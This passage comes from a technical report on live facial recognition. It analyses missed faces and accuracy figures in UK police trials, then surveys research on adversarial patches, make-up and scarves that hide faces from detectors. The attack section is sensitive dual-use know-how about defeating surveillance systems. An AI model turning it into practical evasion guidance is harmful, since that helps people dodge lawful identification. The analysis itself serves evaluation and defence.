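The expected number of false matches is *K* · *N* · *p*, where *p* is the chance that a comparison with the wrong person passes the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in a million. The woman's five seconds would then produce about 1,600 false matches if the system made a template for every window, 0.1 if it made one per frame, and 0.0008 if it made one per track. The figure of 1,600 holds only if a piece of wall is as likely to match a wanted person as a stranger's face is. The true chance could be higher or lower, and it may differ between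 recognisers.

An operator could raise the matching threshold to suppress these matches, but the system would then miss more of the people it is supposed to find. Rejecting walls with a separate detection threshold avoids that particular trade-off. A tracker also needs the detector's boxes to start a track, and the London software needs them to blur the faces of people without a match.

### Detection inside the camera

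A camera with its own processor can run the face detector and send only the cropped faces to a server. At three bytes per pixel, an uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up 6.2 megabytes. An aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels takes up 38 kilobytes, about 1/165 as much. If the camera selects one crop per track, it sends 38 kilobytes for the woman's five seconds of video instead of about 750 megabytes of uncompressed frames.

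The saving is much smaller in practice, because cameras compress video before they send it. But compression makes recognition harder. Grother and colleagues list it among the causes of lost facial detail, and say that almost all video transmission and storage requires it. A camera that detects faces on board can crop them from the original frame before compression removes any detail.

This division of work also helps as a system grows, because computing costs rise in proportion to the number of cameras, according to MeriTalk. If each camera handles *F* · *d* on its own processor, a new camera adds work to the server only when it finds faces. The watchlist can stay on the server, so cameras in the street do not need copies of it. But a camera's processor is usually weaker than a server's, so the installer may have to choose a smaller detector or a lower frame rate.

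The camera could also make the template. A template of 512 four-byte numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes, so sending it would reduce the traffic again, but the camera would need enough computing power to run the recogniser. Since templates have no common format, the camera and the server would also have to use the same recogniser. Replacing it would mean updating every camera and enrolling the whole watchlist again.

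When detection runs in the camera and the server receives only face crops, the server has no picture of anyone the detector missed. With the full video, an investigator could search again later with a better detector or look through the footage by eye. The installer can keep that option by also recording compressed video, either in the camera or on the server, but this takes more storage or uses some of the saved bandwidth.

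## How often faces are missed, and whether accuracy figures show it

A failure to acquire occurs when a person passes the camera but no usable face reaches the recogniser. Some testers calculate accuracy over everyone who walked past, which counts that person as a miss, while others calculate it only over the faces the software found, which leaves the person out.

### Why no usable face arrives

Sometimes the camera never captures a person's face because they are looking down or hidden behind someone else. Grother and colleagues expect some failures of this kind even in a perfectly designed system. A better detector doesn't help in these cases, because the picture contains no face.

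In other cases the face is visible but scores below the detection threshold, or the software never processes it. Mansfield's (2023) *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, a test of police systems by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, notes that live software has to return results within seconds. In a crowd it may therefore have to limit how many faces it processes per frame, or how many frames it processes.

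A quality filter can also reject a face that the detector has found. In the NEC software that Mansfield tested, one group of settings controls how reliable a detection must be, how directly the face must point at the camera and how many pixels must lie between the eyes. An operator who gets no alert can't tell whether the detector missed a face or a quality setting rejected it.

### Share acquired and share matched

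The two stages multiply:

share identified = share acquired × share matched among those acquired

Suppose 2,000 people on a watchlist walk past a camera over a year. The system acquires 85% of them, or 1,700, and matches 95% of those, or 1,615. It therefore identifies 80.75% of the 2,000. Of the 385 it misses, 300 never reached the recogniser, and 85 reached it but scored too low to match.

If an attack on the detector cuts acquisition to 10%, the recogniser receives 200 faces and matches 190 of them, so the system identifies 9.5% of the people who passed. The match rate among detected faces is still 95%, so a supplier who measured only that rate would see no change.

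The match rate can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose that, without any attack, the operator tightens the quality settings, and the system now rejects the 200 poorest-quality faces of the 1,700. The recogniser would have matched 130 of these, so its matches fall from 1,615 to 1,485. Its match rate still rises from 95% to 99%, because it is now calculated on only 1,500 faces.

| Case | Acquired | Identified | Miss rate, failures to acquire counted | Miss rate, failures to acquire left out |
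|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 1,700 | 1,615 | 19.25% | 5% |
| Attack on the detector | 200 | 190 | 90.5% | 5% |
| Stricter quality settings | 1,500 | 1,485 | 25.75% | 1% |

To count failures to acquire, testers therefore need a record of who passed the camera that doesn't come from the software.

### Faces per minute in a transport terminus

NIST's FIVE test of prototypes from 2015 counts failures to acquire as misses, because a clip without a template scores zero. In the same test, Grother and colleagues found that the algorithms reported anywhere from 8 to 150 faces a minute on the same 20 hours of video from a transport terminus. The more accurate ones mostly reported 10 to 15.

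The true number of faces is unknown. To find it, someone would have to decide what counts as a face, then watch all 20 hours and mark every one. The algorithms' counts can't replace this. An algorithm that reports 150 faces a minute may be finding small faces that the others miss, or it may be reporting false or repeated ones. Even the agreement on 10 to 15 is weak evidence of the true number, since several algorithms may miss the same distant faces.

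The miss rate has a firmer basis because it concerns enrolled actors. With 480 people enrolled and a matching threshold that allowed ten false positives, the best algorithm missed about 20% of the enrolled actors. That figure includes failures to acquire but doesn't separate them from other misses.

### Four thousand walks past police cameras

British tests of police systems give newer figures. In July and August 2022, the National Physical Laboratory sent 401 people into the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each wore a badge with a barcode, and staff scanned it for every walk past the cameras, logging about 4,000 walks. The laboratory later replayed the police video through NEC's NeoFace V4, the software the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. The watchlist contained the participants and about 178,000 custody photographs.

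Mansfield compared the software's matches with the barcode log, so a participant the detector never found counts as a miss. At the default matching threshold of 0.60, the system identified participants on 89% of their walks. Earlier versions had averaged about 72% in previous trials.

The same software also searched for the participants using about 4,000 still photographs, which testers had cropped to one face each, and it ranked the right person first every time. All but 13 of the correct matches scored at least 0.653, so a threshold of 0.60 would have rejected at most 13. The recogniser could evidently match these people from a good picture, and the losses in the street came from faces that were hidden, undetected or poorly captured.

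Mansfield tried several matching thresholds and also relaxed the detection settings for the London videos.

| Matching threshold | Detection settings | Identified | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | original | 79% | 0% |
| 0.60 | original | 85% | 0.25% |
| 0.60 | relaxed | 89% | 0.30% |
| 0.58 | original | 88% | 0.48% |
| 0.56 | original | 94% | 1.15% |

With the matching threshold at 0.60, relaxing the detection settings raised identification by four percentage points and the number of walks with a false positive from 10 to 12. Lowering the matching threshold to 0.58 instead gained three points and raised false positives to about 19. Letting more faces through therefore identified more people with fewer added false positives in this test, although there were too few false positives to give the difference much weight. The detection settings can only be relaxed so far, because every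 additional face takes computing time and the servers had to keep up with live video.

The table also puts an upper limit on failures to acquire, because a system can't identify anyone whose face it hasn't acquired. With the original detection settings and a threshold of 0.56, the system identified people on 94% of the walks, so it failed to acquire a usable face on at most about 6%. At 0.64 it missed 21%, so on at least about 15% of the walks the recogniser received a face but scored it too low.

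The row for 0.64 is relevant to London because the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 0.64 as the minimum threshold setting for deployments from January to early September. The force was still using NeoFace V4 in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. 79% is therefore a better guide to the London system than the headline 89%, unless the police have relaxed the detection settings or NEC has improved the software.

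In Cardiff, the quality settings excluded faces that the recogniser could have matched. Extreme heat made the cameras fail, and the operators set up a single replacement camera without the usual adjustments. Its video showed smaller, less frontal faces, and the system identified significantly fewer participants. When the laboratory replayed the video with settings that accepted such faces, accuracy returned to its earlier level.

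The figure of at most 6% probably understates how often a street system fails to acquire a face. The testers asked participants not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera and not to bunch together, though they could wear hats and sunglasses. Mansfield acknowledges that some people in a real crowd don't show their faces, by accident or on purpose, but says the study focused on the faces that the system processed.

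### The same video with different software

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the 2022 videos to test the software that Essex Police use. At a matching threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software identified participants 89.3% of the time.

The evaluation is inconsistent about whether to count undetected people. Its glossary defines the rate as a share of searches, which excludes them, because a person the detector never finds doesn't lead to a search. But in the analysis, the laboratory divided by each participant's logged walks, including those for which the software had recorded nothing, so undetected participants count as misses. The Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's public summary, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*, also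 explains the rate in terms of a person in the video stream.

At a threshold of 40 the software identified 95.4%, so failures to acquire can't have exceeded 4.6%. At 55 it missed 10.7%, and at least 6.1 percentage points of that came from faces the recogniser had received. The exact split between detection and recognition failures is unknown because the laboratory set the software to record only matches that scored 35 or more. A walk without a record could mean an undetected face or a detected one with a very low score.

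In Oxford Street on 7 July, NEC's software identified participants on 90% of walks and Corsight's on 84%. In the same street on 16 July, NEC's identified them on 83% and Corsight's on 85%. Both products processed the same video, so hidden faces can't explain all the misses. On at least 6% of the walks on 7 July, NEC's software identified a participant whom Corsight's missed, so the participant's face must have been visible.

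### 89% or 51%

A field test of the Corsight software produced a much lower figure. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past working police cameras in Chelmsford. Biometric Update reports that the system, at the same threshold of 55, correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. Neither article explains how the researchers counted actors whose faces the software never detected.

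Under the formula, either a low acquisition rate or a low match rate could explain the 50.7% in Chelmsford. In the laboratory's test, the match rate among acquired faces at threshold 55 was between 89.3%, if the system acquired everyone, and 93.6%, if it acquired 95.4% of people. If the recogniser did equally well in Chelmsford, the system acquired only 54% to 57% of the actors. If the system acquired 95.4% of the actors, the recogniser matched only 53% of the faces it received. If the 50.7% leaves out undetected actors, the system identified an even smaller share of the people who passed.

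These explanations call for different fixes. If acquisition was poor, the police could move the cameras or relax the detection settings. If matching was poor, they would need better watchlist photographs, a lower matching threshold or a better recogniser. The tests also used different streets and cameras, and the laboratory enrolled photographs taken on the day of the walks, which should make matching easier.

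In November 2025, an ethics committee that advises public services in Essex suggested that the police bring both research teams together to look for an explanation, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). Essex Police's account of the two studies, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), discusses thresholds, false alarms and differences between groups, but doesn't explain the gap between 89% and 51% or mention undetected faces.

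### What "faces seen" counts

Police records of real deployments can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows which wanted people were in the street. For each deployment, the Metropolitan Police publish the size of the watchlist, the number of true and false alerts and an estimate of "faces seen", but not how many people walked past. On Leytonstone High Road on 5 August 2026, the system ran for just over four hours, detected an estimated 1,699 faces and raised no alert. That could mean that nobody on the watchlist passed, or that someone did and the detector never found their face.

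The software may count one person several times, so the number of faces seen isn't the number of people. That number probably comes from the software's own detections, since counting a crowd by hand is impractical. If so, it also leaves out everyone the detector missed.

Two deployments near Bond Street station show how hard it is to interpret the number of faces recorded. On 24 March the police recorded 24,408 faces in 3 hours 22 minutes, and on 27 August 4,715 faces in 3 hours 45 minutes. Both deployments produced seven alerts, from watchlists of similar size. In August the street may have been quieter, the camera may have covered less of the pavement, or the software may have detected a smaller share of the faces present. The equal number of alerts doesn't show which explanation is right, because such small numbers vary by chance.

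The police calculate the false alert rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of faces the system detects. At Cricklewood Broadway on 3 August, one false alert among 3,500 faces gave a rate of 0.028%. The same false alert would give a higher rate if the detector found fewer faces. Counting the same people repeatedly lowers the rate without making anyone in the street less likely to be falsely matched.

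The Metropolitan Police gave a false alert rate of 0.0003% for 2025, from more than three million faces, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. If the software had counted each person three times on average, the rate per person would have been about 0.001%, which is still very low. But the number of people scanned would have been about one million, not the "over 3 million people" reported by the campaign group Big Brother Watch (2025). The national total of 13.3 million faces scanned since 2015, which Jacques (2025) cites from a consultancy's analysis in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, may also count some people more than once.

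Laboratory and police rates also use different denominators. The National Physical Laboratory divided false positives by the number of walks past the camera, but Essex Police compare the resulting rate with a national limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces scanned. The two measures agree only if each walk counts as exactly one face.

The Essex figures also illustrate how many people such records may leave out. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, lists 76 deployments at a threshold of 55, with 2,586,230 faces seen, 350 positive alerts and four false ones. Suppose each of the 350 alerts correctly identified one wanted person on one walk past the cameras. If the system identifies 89.3% of wanted people who pass, about 392 passed and it missed 42. If it identifies 50.7%, about 690 passed and it missed 340. Both estimates assume that the system identifies wanted people as often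 as it identified the test participants, but the photographs of wanted people may be years old, and some of these people may try to avoid the cameras.

Essex Police resumed live facial recognition deployments in April 2026 after a pause. The software company has announced that the system scanned 353,000 faces in these deployments without a false match, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The number of false matches doesn't include wanted people who walked past unnoticed.

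### Differences between groups

The British tests measured how often the software identified people in different groups, so their figures combine detection with matching. The clearest sign that acquisition differed between groups is the gap between shorter and taller participants. On the most crowded day, 16 July, NEC's software identified participants shorter than 170 cm 77% of the time and taller ones 91% of the time. Mansfield suggests that other people hid the shorter participants from the camera. Over all five days, the system identified participants 91% of the time when up to 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera and 85% of the time when there were more.

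Crowding can make a difference in acquisition look like a difference in how well the software recognises a group. The identification rate was 84% for participants under 21 and 90% for older ones. But most of the younger participants were police cadets who came on the busiest day, and Mansfield attributes their lower rate to a combination of age, height and crowding. Women are shorter than men on average, so crowds could also hide their faces more often. The overall rates of 87% for women and 90% for men didn't differ significantly.

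Wilding and Booth report that in the Cambridge test, the Corsight software was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. The National Physical Laboratory found a difference in the same direction. At a threshold of 55, the software identified 90.8% of Black participants and 87.6% of white ones, but the variation between ethnic groups wasn't statistically significant. At 40, it identified 97.4% and 94.2%, and the variation was only just significant, with no correction for the number of comparisons.

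The gap between the groups is 3.2 points at both thresholds, since each group lost 6.6 points when the threshold was raised from 40 to 55. The gap therefore comes from walks on which the software found no correct match even at 40, either because it never acquired the face or because the recogniser gave it a very low score. This is consistent with a difference in detection, but there are other possible explanations. More Black participants attended on 28 July, the day with the best results, and the laboratory says this contributed to the differences between groups.

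Wilding and Booth mention another possible cause, that the developers overtrained the algorithm on Black people's faces, and report that experts believe different settings could correct the problem. Changing the matching threshold alone would probably not be enough, because in the laboratory's results the gap between Black and white participants stayed at about three or four points at every threshold from 45 to 63.

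## Attacks that hide a face from the detector

The British systems missed faces because of crowds, posture, camera settings and ordinary detector errors. In a hiding attack, someone causes the miss on purpose. Researchers have tried scarves, make-up, infrared lights and patches. A patch is a limited area filled with a pattern computed to mislead a neural network. Researchers have hidden faces from many detectors, including those in several phones, but mostly in edited photographs or less than a metre from the camera.

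### Lowering every box

Several candidate boxes usually cover the same face, as boxes A and B do on the woman in the invented example. The software deleted B only because it duplicated A. If an attacker lowers A's score below the threshold but not B's, the software reports B, and the recogniser still receives a usable crop. The attacker therefore has to lower the scores of all the boxes that cover the face.

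The same pattern also has to work as the person moves. Let *c* stand for one combination of pose, distance and lighting, and *C* for all the combinations that the attacker expects. The picture under condition *c* is *x*(*c*), and *δ*(*c*) is the change that the pattern makes to it, which is zero outside a limited region. If *B* is the set of boxes covering the face, *s* a box's score and *τ* the detection threshold, the attacker wants

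*s*(*b*, *x*(*c*) + *δ*(*c*)) < *τ* for every *b* in *B* and every *c* in *C*

Researchers can't check a pattern under every condition, so they search for one that lowers the detector's scores on average over many sample pictures, a method called expectation over transformation. A pattern that works well on average can still fail at a particular angle or distance, and a person on video may pass through that angle or distance.

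How much the attacker has to change depends on the detection threshold *τ*. Suppose the network's output for "face" exceeds its output for "no face" by 5, which gives a score of 0.993. The attacker only has to reduce that difference by about 0.4 to get below a threshold of 0.99, but has to remove all of it to reach a threshold of 0.5. A success rate measured at a high threshold can therefore make an attack look stronger than it would be in a system with a lower one.

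In an attack on the recogniser, the detector still finds the face, but the attacker tries to change the template so that its similarity to the person's enrolled template falls below the matching threshold. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) describes a wearable patch designed to reduce the identity similarity score as much as possible. Whether such a patch works depends on which picture of the wearer is on the list. The police could enrol a better photograph or lower the matching threshold, and the system might then identify the wearer.

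A hiding attack doesn't depend on the watchlist, because the detector doesn't use one. In principle, one pattern could hide several people, whether or not they are on a watchlist, and changing the watchlist or the matching threshold would make no difference.

### What the attacker knows

Most early studies assume that the attacker has a copy of the detector and can read all its weights. This is realistic for detectors such as MTCNN or SCRFD, which anyone can download. With this access, the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects each score and adjust the pattern step by step.

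Other attacks need only the detector's scores. The attacker submits a picture, reads the score, changes the pattern slightly and tries again. This can take many attempts. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), which covers general object detectors, compares its own method with an earlier one that lowered a detector's average precision by 43 percentage points to 23.2% within 110,000 queries. A passer-by can't query a police camera this way, because only the operators can see its scores, if anyone can.

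An attacker who has neither the model nor its scores can calculate a pattern using public detectors and hope that it also works on the unknown one. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker would have to rely on transfer to fool a closed commercial system in the street.

### Disguises against Facebook's detector

Covering the face requires no knowledge of the detector. In 2016, Wilber and colleagues tested how well this worked against Facebook's detector, without knowing its internals. They uploaded collections of photographs to test accounts and recorded which faces the site marked. Two of the collections showed people with and without ordinary face coverings.

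| Collection | What the people wore | Photographs | Faces found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARFace | nothing over the face | 417 | 99.5% |
| ARFace | sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% |
| ARFace | scarf | 417 | 88.0% |
| UMB-DB | nothing over the face | 883 | 99.8% |
| UMB-DB | hat | 183 | 94.5% |
| UMB-DB | scarf | 151 | 57.0% |

Scarves hid faces best, but Facebook's detector still found more than half of the faces behind them. Wilber and colleagues suggest that the two figures for scarves differ because the scarves in UMB-DB usually covered more of the face and more of the people in it had their eyes closed. In a third collection, of 1,345 photographs chosen mainly for partly covered faces, the detector found 97.8% of the faces.

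Two purpose-built disguises also failed on the photographs that Wilber and colleagues chose. They were the Privacy Visor, glasses with infrared lights that wash out the face in a digital picture, and CV Dazzle, a style of make-up and hair. Both sometimes prevented detection, but Wilber and colleagues point out that a few good detections are enough to start building a model of someone's face. They give no success rate for either disguise.

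Adam Harvey Studio, which created CV Dazzle, says the first designs altered the light and dark areas of the face that a particular algorithm expects. One targeted the Viola-Jones detector, which measures these contrasts. The studio says each design is specific to the wearer and the algorithm, so a design that fails against Facebook's detector may still work against Viola-Jones.

Wilber and colleagues also edited photographs before uploading them. When they added strong random noise, the detector found only about 22% of the faces, although people could still see them easily. When they made the pictures almost black, the detector found 94% of the faces, but people struggled to find them. Whether a person can see a face is therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will find it. These edits require control of the picture file, which a person walking past a surveillance camera doesn't have.

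### Calculated patterns

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a crime*, designed patterned eyeglasses mainly to fool recognisers whose internals they knew. A wearer could avoid being recognised or pass for someone else. They also showed that similar techniques could stop a detector from finding a face.

In 2019 Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues attacked the face detector MTCNN with printed patterns that people wore in front of a camera (*Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*). They expected MTCNN to be a hard target, because its first network examines only 12 by 12 pixels at a time and so is hardly affected by small disturbances on a face. But a face must pass all three of MTCNN's networks to be detected, so they attacked only the first.

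The researchers filmed people at close, middle and far range and measured how often MTCNN missed the face. They concluded that the attack works in the physical world. It had two large limits: they had full knowledge of the detector, and the patterns did not transfer well to people whose pictures they hadn't used in the calculation.

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, looked for a single pattern that would hide any face. They added patterns digitally to the faces in WIDER FACE and tested a detector they call SLN. The table gives the share of faces found and the precision for the easy part of WIDER FACE, at a detection threshold of 0.99.

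| What covers part of the face | Faces found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Photograph of another face | 30.2–39.5% | 51.8–98.4% |
| Pattern calculated to hide the face | 0–5.0% | 0–10.2% |
| Pattern calculated to hide the face without being reported itself | 20.6–25.5% | 98.2–98.5% |

Part of the loss comes from covering the face. Random noise reduced the share of faces found by 18.5 percentage points. A pasted photograph roughly halved that share, although Yang and colleagues don't consider that drop significant. The calculated patterns hid nearly every face.

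These patterns came to look like faces whether the researchers started the calculation from random noise, from pictures of a lemon, a bottle, a parachute and other objects, or from photographs of faces. The detector reported the pattern as a face and scored it higher than the real face, which is why precision collapsed. Such a pattern is both a hiding attack and a false-face attack.

A plausible reason is that training treats a box much too large for the face inside it as a non-face, so a small, convincing face within a larger one may lower the larger box's score. Yang and colleagues themselves point to the number of candidate boxes, because the attacker has to lower so many scores at once that the detector behaves like a group of models that must all be fooled.

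If the detector reports the pattern itself as a face, the attack has failed for someone who wants the system to report nothing. When Yang and colleagues required that the pattern not be reported either, the detector still found more than a fifth of the real faces. Hiding a face was clearly harder in this experiment when the pattern also had to go undetected.

The threshold of 0.99 also makes the attack look more effective than it is, because a face that still scores 0.98 counts as hidden. Even without an attack, the detector at this threshold missed 26.6% of the easy faces and found only 22.5% of the faces in the whole collection. At a threshold of 0.5, the patterns would have hidden fewer faces, perhaps far fewer.

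### Patterns away from the face

A pattern on a wall or a poster would be more convenient for an attacker, because nobody would have to wear it. In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) tested this digitally by adding patterns to the background of video frames. The detector S3FD still found 1,967 of 3,000 faces in indoor recordings of people walking and 3,227 of 3,315 in videos of press conferences, so the attack hid about a third of the faces in the first set and under 3% in the second. They attribute the difference to face size, because the walking videos contain many small faces and the press conferences mostly large ones.

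Such attacks have limited effect because a face detector scores a small face using only a small area around the face, so pixels elsewhere in the frame hardly matter. Okano and colleagues tested two older methods with a single patch in a random position, and more than 98% of the faces in both sets remained detectable.

Their results also show that average precision, a common measure, can be misleading. On the walking videos, it remained at 99.9% although the detector missed a third of the faces. With one of the older methods, it fell to 4% because the patch caused 38,235 false detections, although the detector still found 2,967 of the 3,000 faces. Yang and colleagues had warned about this problem. If an attack lowers the scores of all real faces equally, their ranking above the background stays the same and so does the average precision, even when every face has dropped below the threshold.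 For a hiding attack, the share of faces found at a fixed threshold is more informative.

### From one detector to another

In much of the early work, attacks designed for one detector worked poorly against others. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, printed patches that hid people from a YOLO-family person detector, but acknowledged that the patches did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

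Yang and colleagues tested whether patterns calculated on one face detector also work against another. SLN still detected 29.9% of the easy faces with a pattern calculated on SSD, and 28.7% with one calculated on RetinaNet. It detected 73.4% without a pattern and 54.9% with random noise, so the calculated patterns lowered detection by about 25 percentage points more than noise did. A pattern calculated on Faster R-CNN left only 3.8% detectable, but the researchers had built their version of Faster R-CNN with SLN as its first stage, so this was hardly a test on an unknown detector.

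A pattern can also fool the detector without fooling the recogniser, or the reverse. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023) tested attacks on a system that combined the MTCNN detector with a recogniser. Attacks aimed at only one component always succeeded against it, but fooled the other less than half the time. All three researchers worked at NEC, which makes the Metropolitan Police's face recognition software, but they did not test that product.

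They then calculated patterns against both components at once, to hide the face from a surveillance camera's detector and to spoil the template in case the hiding failed. Across pictures of five people, average scores from MTCNN's first network fell from 0.74–0.87 to 0.39–0.55. They report complete success for all five people in their table, but "almost all" in the text. The test was digital, with five pictures per person and full knowledge of both models, so it shows that a combined attack is possible but not how often one would work in a street.

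Singh and colleagues also describe systems with a "no face alarm", which goes off when a picture contains no detectable face. A camera at a door may have one because everyone there is supposed to show their face. To avoid setting off the alarm, an attacker has to remain detectable while fooling the recogniser. This was difficult with large patterns. Large eyeglass frames with random noise reduced the first network's average score to around 0.5 and made the faces undetectable. The researchers had to calculate a pattern that raised the score again, to between 0.79 and 0.95. A surveillance system watching a public street usually has no such alarm, because people often look away or walk out of view.

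### Phones, apps and a surveillance camera

*Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence on unknown detectors. Ma and colleagues calculated patterns on three public detectors and tested printed versions on other systems. Earlier attacks had mostly lowered the scores of a particular model. Ma and colleagues instead estimated which parts of the picture each public detector relied on, combined the estimates, and looked for a pattern that shifted all three detectors' focus away from the face. They reason that different detectors rely on much the same facial features, so a pattern that disrupts the use of those features should also affect an unknown detector.

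The tests covered the camera apps of Windows 10 and of four phones (a Samsung S10 5G, an iPhone XR, a Xiaomi Redmi K20 Pro and a Vivo X21), the photo app B612, the face payment function of Alipay, and a surveillance camera that also measures body temperature. Seventeen people took part. Each system found the face when the person wore no patches or patches with random textures, but not when the person wore the calculated patches. The random patches served as a control and showed that covering the same area wasn't enough to prevent detection.

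For these products, Ma and colleagues print example pictures and describe the results as consistent, but they don't give success rates. They also tested two research detectors, Light-DSFD and Yoloface, with 200 photographs taken at each of three distances. At 60 centimetres, the face went undetected in 97.5% of the photographs. Two earlier physical attacks, including the one by Kaziakhmedov and colleagues, were less successful under the same conditions.

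Newer detectors were also vulnerable. Ma and colleagues measured how the patches affected the scores of six models they had not used to compute them: RetinaFace, SCRFD, CenterFace, YOLO8Face, DBFace and UltraFace. RetinaFace was the most reliable without patches, but the patches greatly lowered its scores. YOLO8Face and DBFace resisted the patches to some extent in good light but failed in the dark. UltraFace could not find faces in the dark even without a patch, so its results there can't be used to judge the attack. SCRFD is common in current open software, so its result matters most there. However, an operator can't work out from an average drop in scores how many faces would fall below a particular system's threshold.

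The iPhone's camera app missed the patched face, but the patches did not defeat the phone's face unlocking, which projects infrared dots onto the face to measure its three-dimensional shape. A flat pattern hardly changes that shape. Ma and colleagues report that the patches defeated face unlocking on the other three phones, which use only an ordinary camera. Since the attack hides a face, those phones presumably stayed locked.

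The patches that worked well were large enough for bystanders to notice, and they quickly became less effective as the researchers made them smaller. The surveillance camera tested was a temperature scanner, which visitors approach closely. Ma and colleagues do not name its maker, and the products they do name do not include NEC's NeoFace or Corsight's software. It is unknown whether their patches would work on the systems British police use.

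### Distance and light

Ma and colleagues ran all their measured tests between 30 and 90 centimetres from the camera. A street camera records most people from several metres away, where a face may be only a few dozen pixels wide. If shrinking the frame for the detector reduces the face to 16 pixels wide, a pattern across a quarter of that width is only four pixels wide and loses most of its structure.

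Ma and colleagues saw signs of this even over the short distances they tested. In good light, three of the six detectors gave patched faces higher scores with each increase in distance. For the other three, scores dropped when the distance increased from 30 to 60 centimetres, then rose at 90. Ma and colleagues suggest that the camera captures the pattern less clearly from further away and that some detectors blur it more by shrinking the picture.

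Tests on general object detectors cover longer distances. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), researchers photographed a printed patch with a phone and found that the attack weakened with distance, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% at 0 metres to 85% at 9 metres. The attack was also weaker in brighter light. These figures can't be applied directly to faces because the detectors were detecting other objects, but the trend is the same.

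Distance also helps the attacker, because a small face scores lower even without a patch. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, faces scored lower in the dark with or without a patch, which made hiding easier. But they warn that very poor light, long distances or blur could make the patches useless. Tests at 90 centimetres don't show which effect would be stronger at ten metres.

### One frame or the whole passage

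An attack's success rate per photograph measures how often the detector misses the face in a single picture. A person walking past a camera has to stay hidden from the detector in every frame that would give the recogniser a usable crop.

Suppose the detector still finds a hidden face in a share *q* of the frames. If the frames were independent of each other, the probability of finding it at least once in *n* frames would be

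*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

For *q* = 5%, the chance of at least one detection in 100 frames (four seconds at 25 frames a second) is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An attack that works in 95% of frames would therefore fail on nearly every walk past the camera. At the 97.5% that Ma and colleagues measured on photographs, the attacker would have an 8% chance of getting through 100 frames undetected. To succeed on nine walks out of ten, the attacker would need to be hidden in about 99.9% of frames.

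But neighbouring frames are not independent, because the person's head, the distance and the light hardly change within a fraction of a second. If the pattern works in one frame, it probably works in the next. To see the effect, suppose the 100 frames fall into groups, and within each group the detector finds the face in every frame or in none.

| How the frames vary | Independent groups | Chance of at least one detection |
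|---|---|---|
| Every frame is independent | 100 | 99.4% |
| Groups of 5 frames | 20 | 64.2% |
| Groups of 25 frames, or one second | 4 | 18.5% |
| All frames succeed or fail together | 1 | 5% |

The per-frame success rate is 95% in every row, but the chance of passing undetected ranges from under 1% to 95%. A per-frame rate is therefore of little use unless we also know how the failures are spread over time.

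Ma and colleagues also filmed videos in which the wearer changed expression, turned the head and varied the distance somewhat. They set the detection threshold to a value typical of commercial systems. In a control video without patches, the detector found the face in all 647 frames. The last column below shows what the other three results would imply for 100 independent frames.

| Distance | Frames | Frames with the face found | Share | Chance of detection in 100 independent frames |
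|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 575 | 3 | 0.5% | 41% |
| 60 cm | 645 | 11 | 1.7% | 82% |
| 90 cm | 352 | 19 | 5.4% | 99.6% |

The attack hid the face from the detector in 94.6% to 99.5% of frames, but the detector still found the face at least once in each of the three videos. The share of frames with a detection was ten times as high at 90 centimetres as at 30, although one video per distance is weak evidence for a trend.

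The videos don't give a reliable rate per passage either, because Ma and colleagues report how many frames the detector found the face in but not when those frames occurred. If the three detections at 30 centimetres were consecutive and came somewhere in the middle of the video, about 21% of all possible stretches of 100 frames would include at least one of them. If they were far apart, up to 63% would. The estimate of 41% lies between these values, but the true figure could be near either.

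They observed that the patches worked less well when the wearer faced the camera directly than when the head was turned. The frames in which hiding fails may therefore often be frontal ones, which a recogniser handles best. A tracker that picks up the face in one such frame may also be able to follow it through later frames in which the detector alone would miss it, giving the system more crops to choose from.

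A single detection still doesn't guarantee identification. The patch covers part of the face and may lower the similarity score, and a quality filter may reject the crop. Ma and colleagues expect such filters to make their attack more effective in commercial systems, but they did not run a recogniser on the frames where the detector found the face. In tests by Singh and colleagues, attacks transferred poorly between components. This suggests that a pattern designed only for the detector would often leave the recogniser able to make a match, but those tests used digital pictures of five people.

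The chance of detecting a face also depends on how many frames the system processes. A camera that records 1.5 frames a second captures only seven or eight frames of a person who is in view for five seconds. If the system had an independent 5% chance of detecting the face in each frame, it would detect it at least once in only 30% to 34% of such passages.

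## Attacks that plant false faces or misplace real ones

A hiding attack causes a miss because the recogniser has nothing to process. In a false-face or landmark-shift attack, the detector reports a face and the later stages run as usual, but on a crop that shows an object or a badly aligned face. This can cause a false match as well as a miss.

### Crops of things that aren't faces

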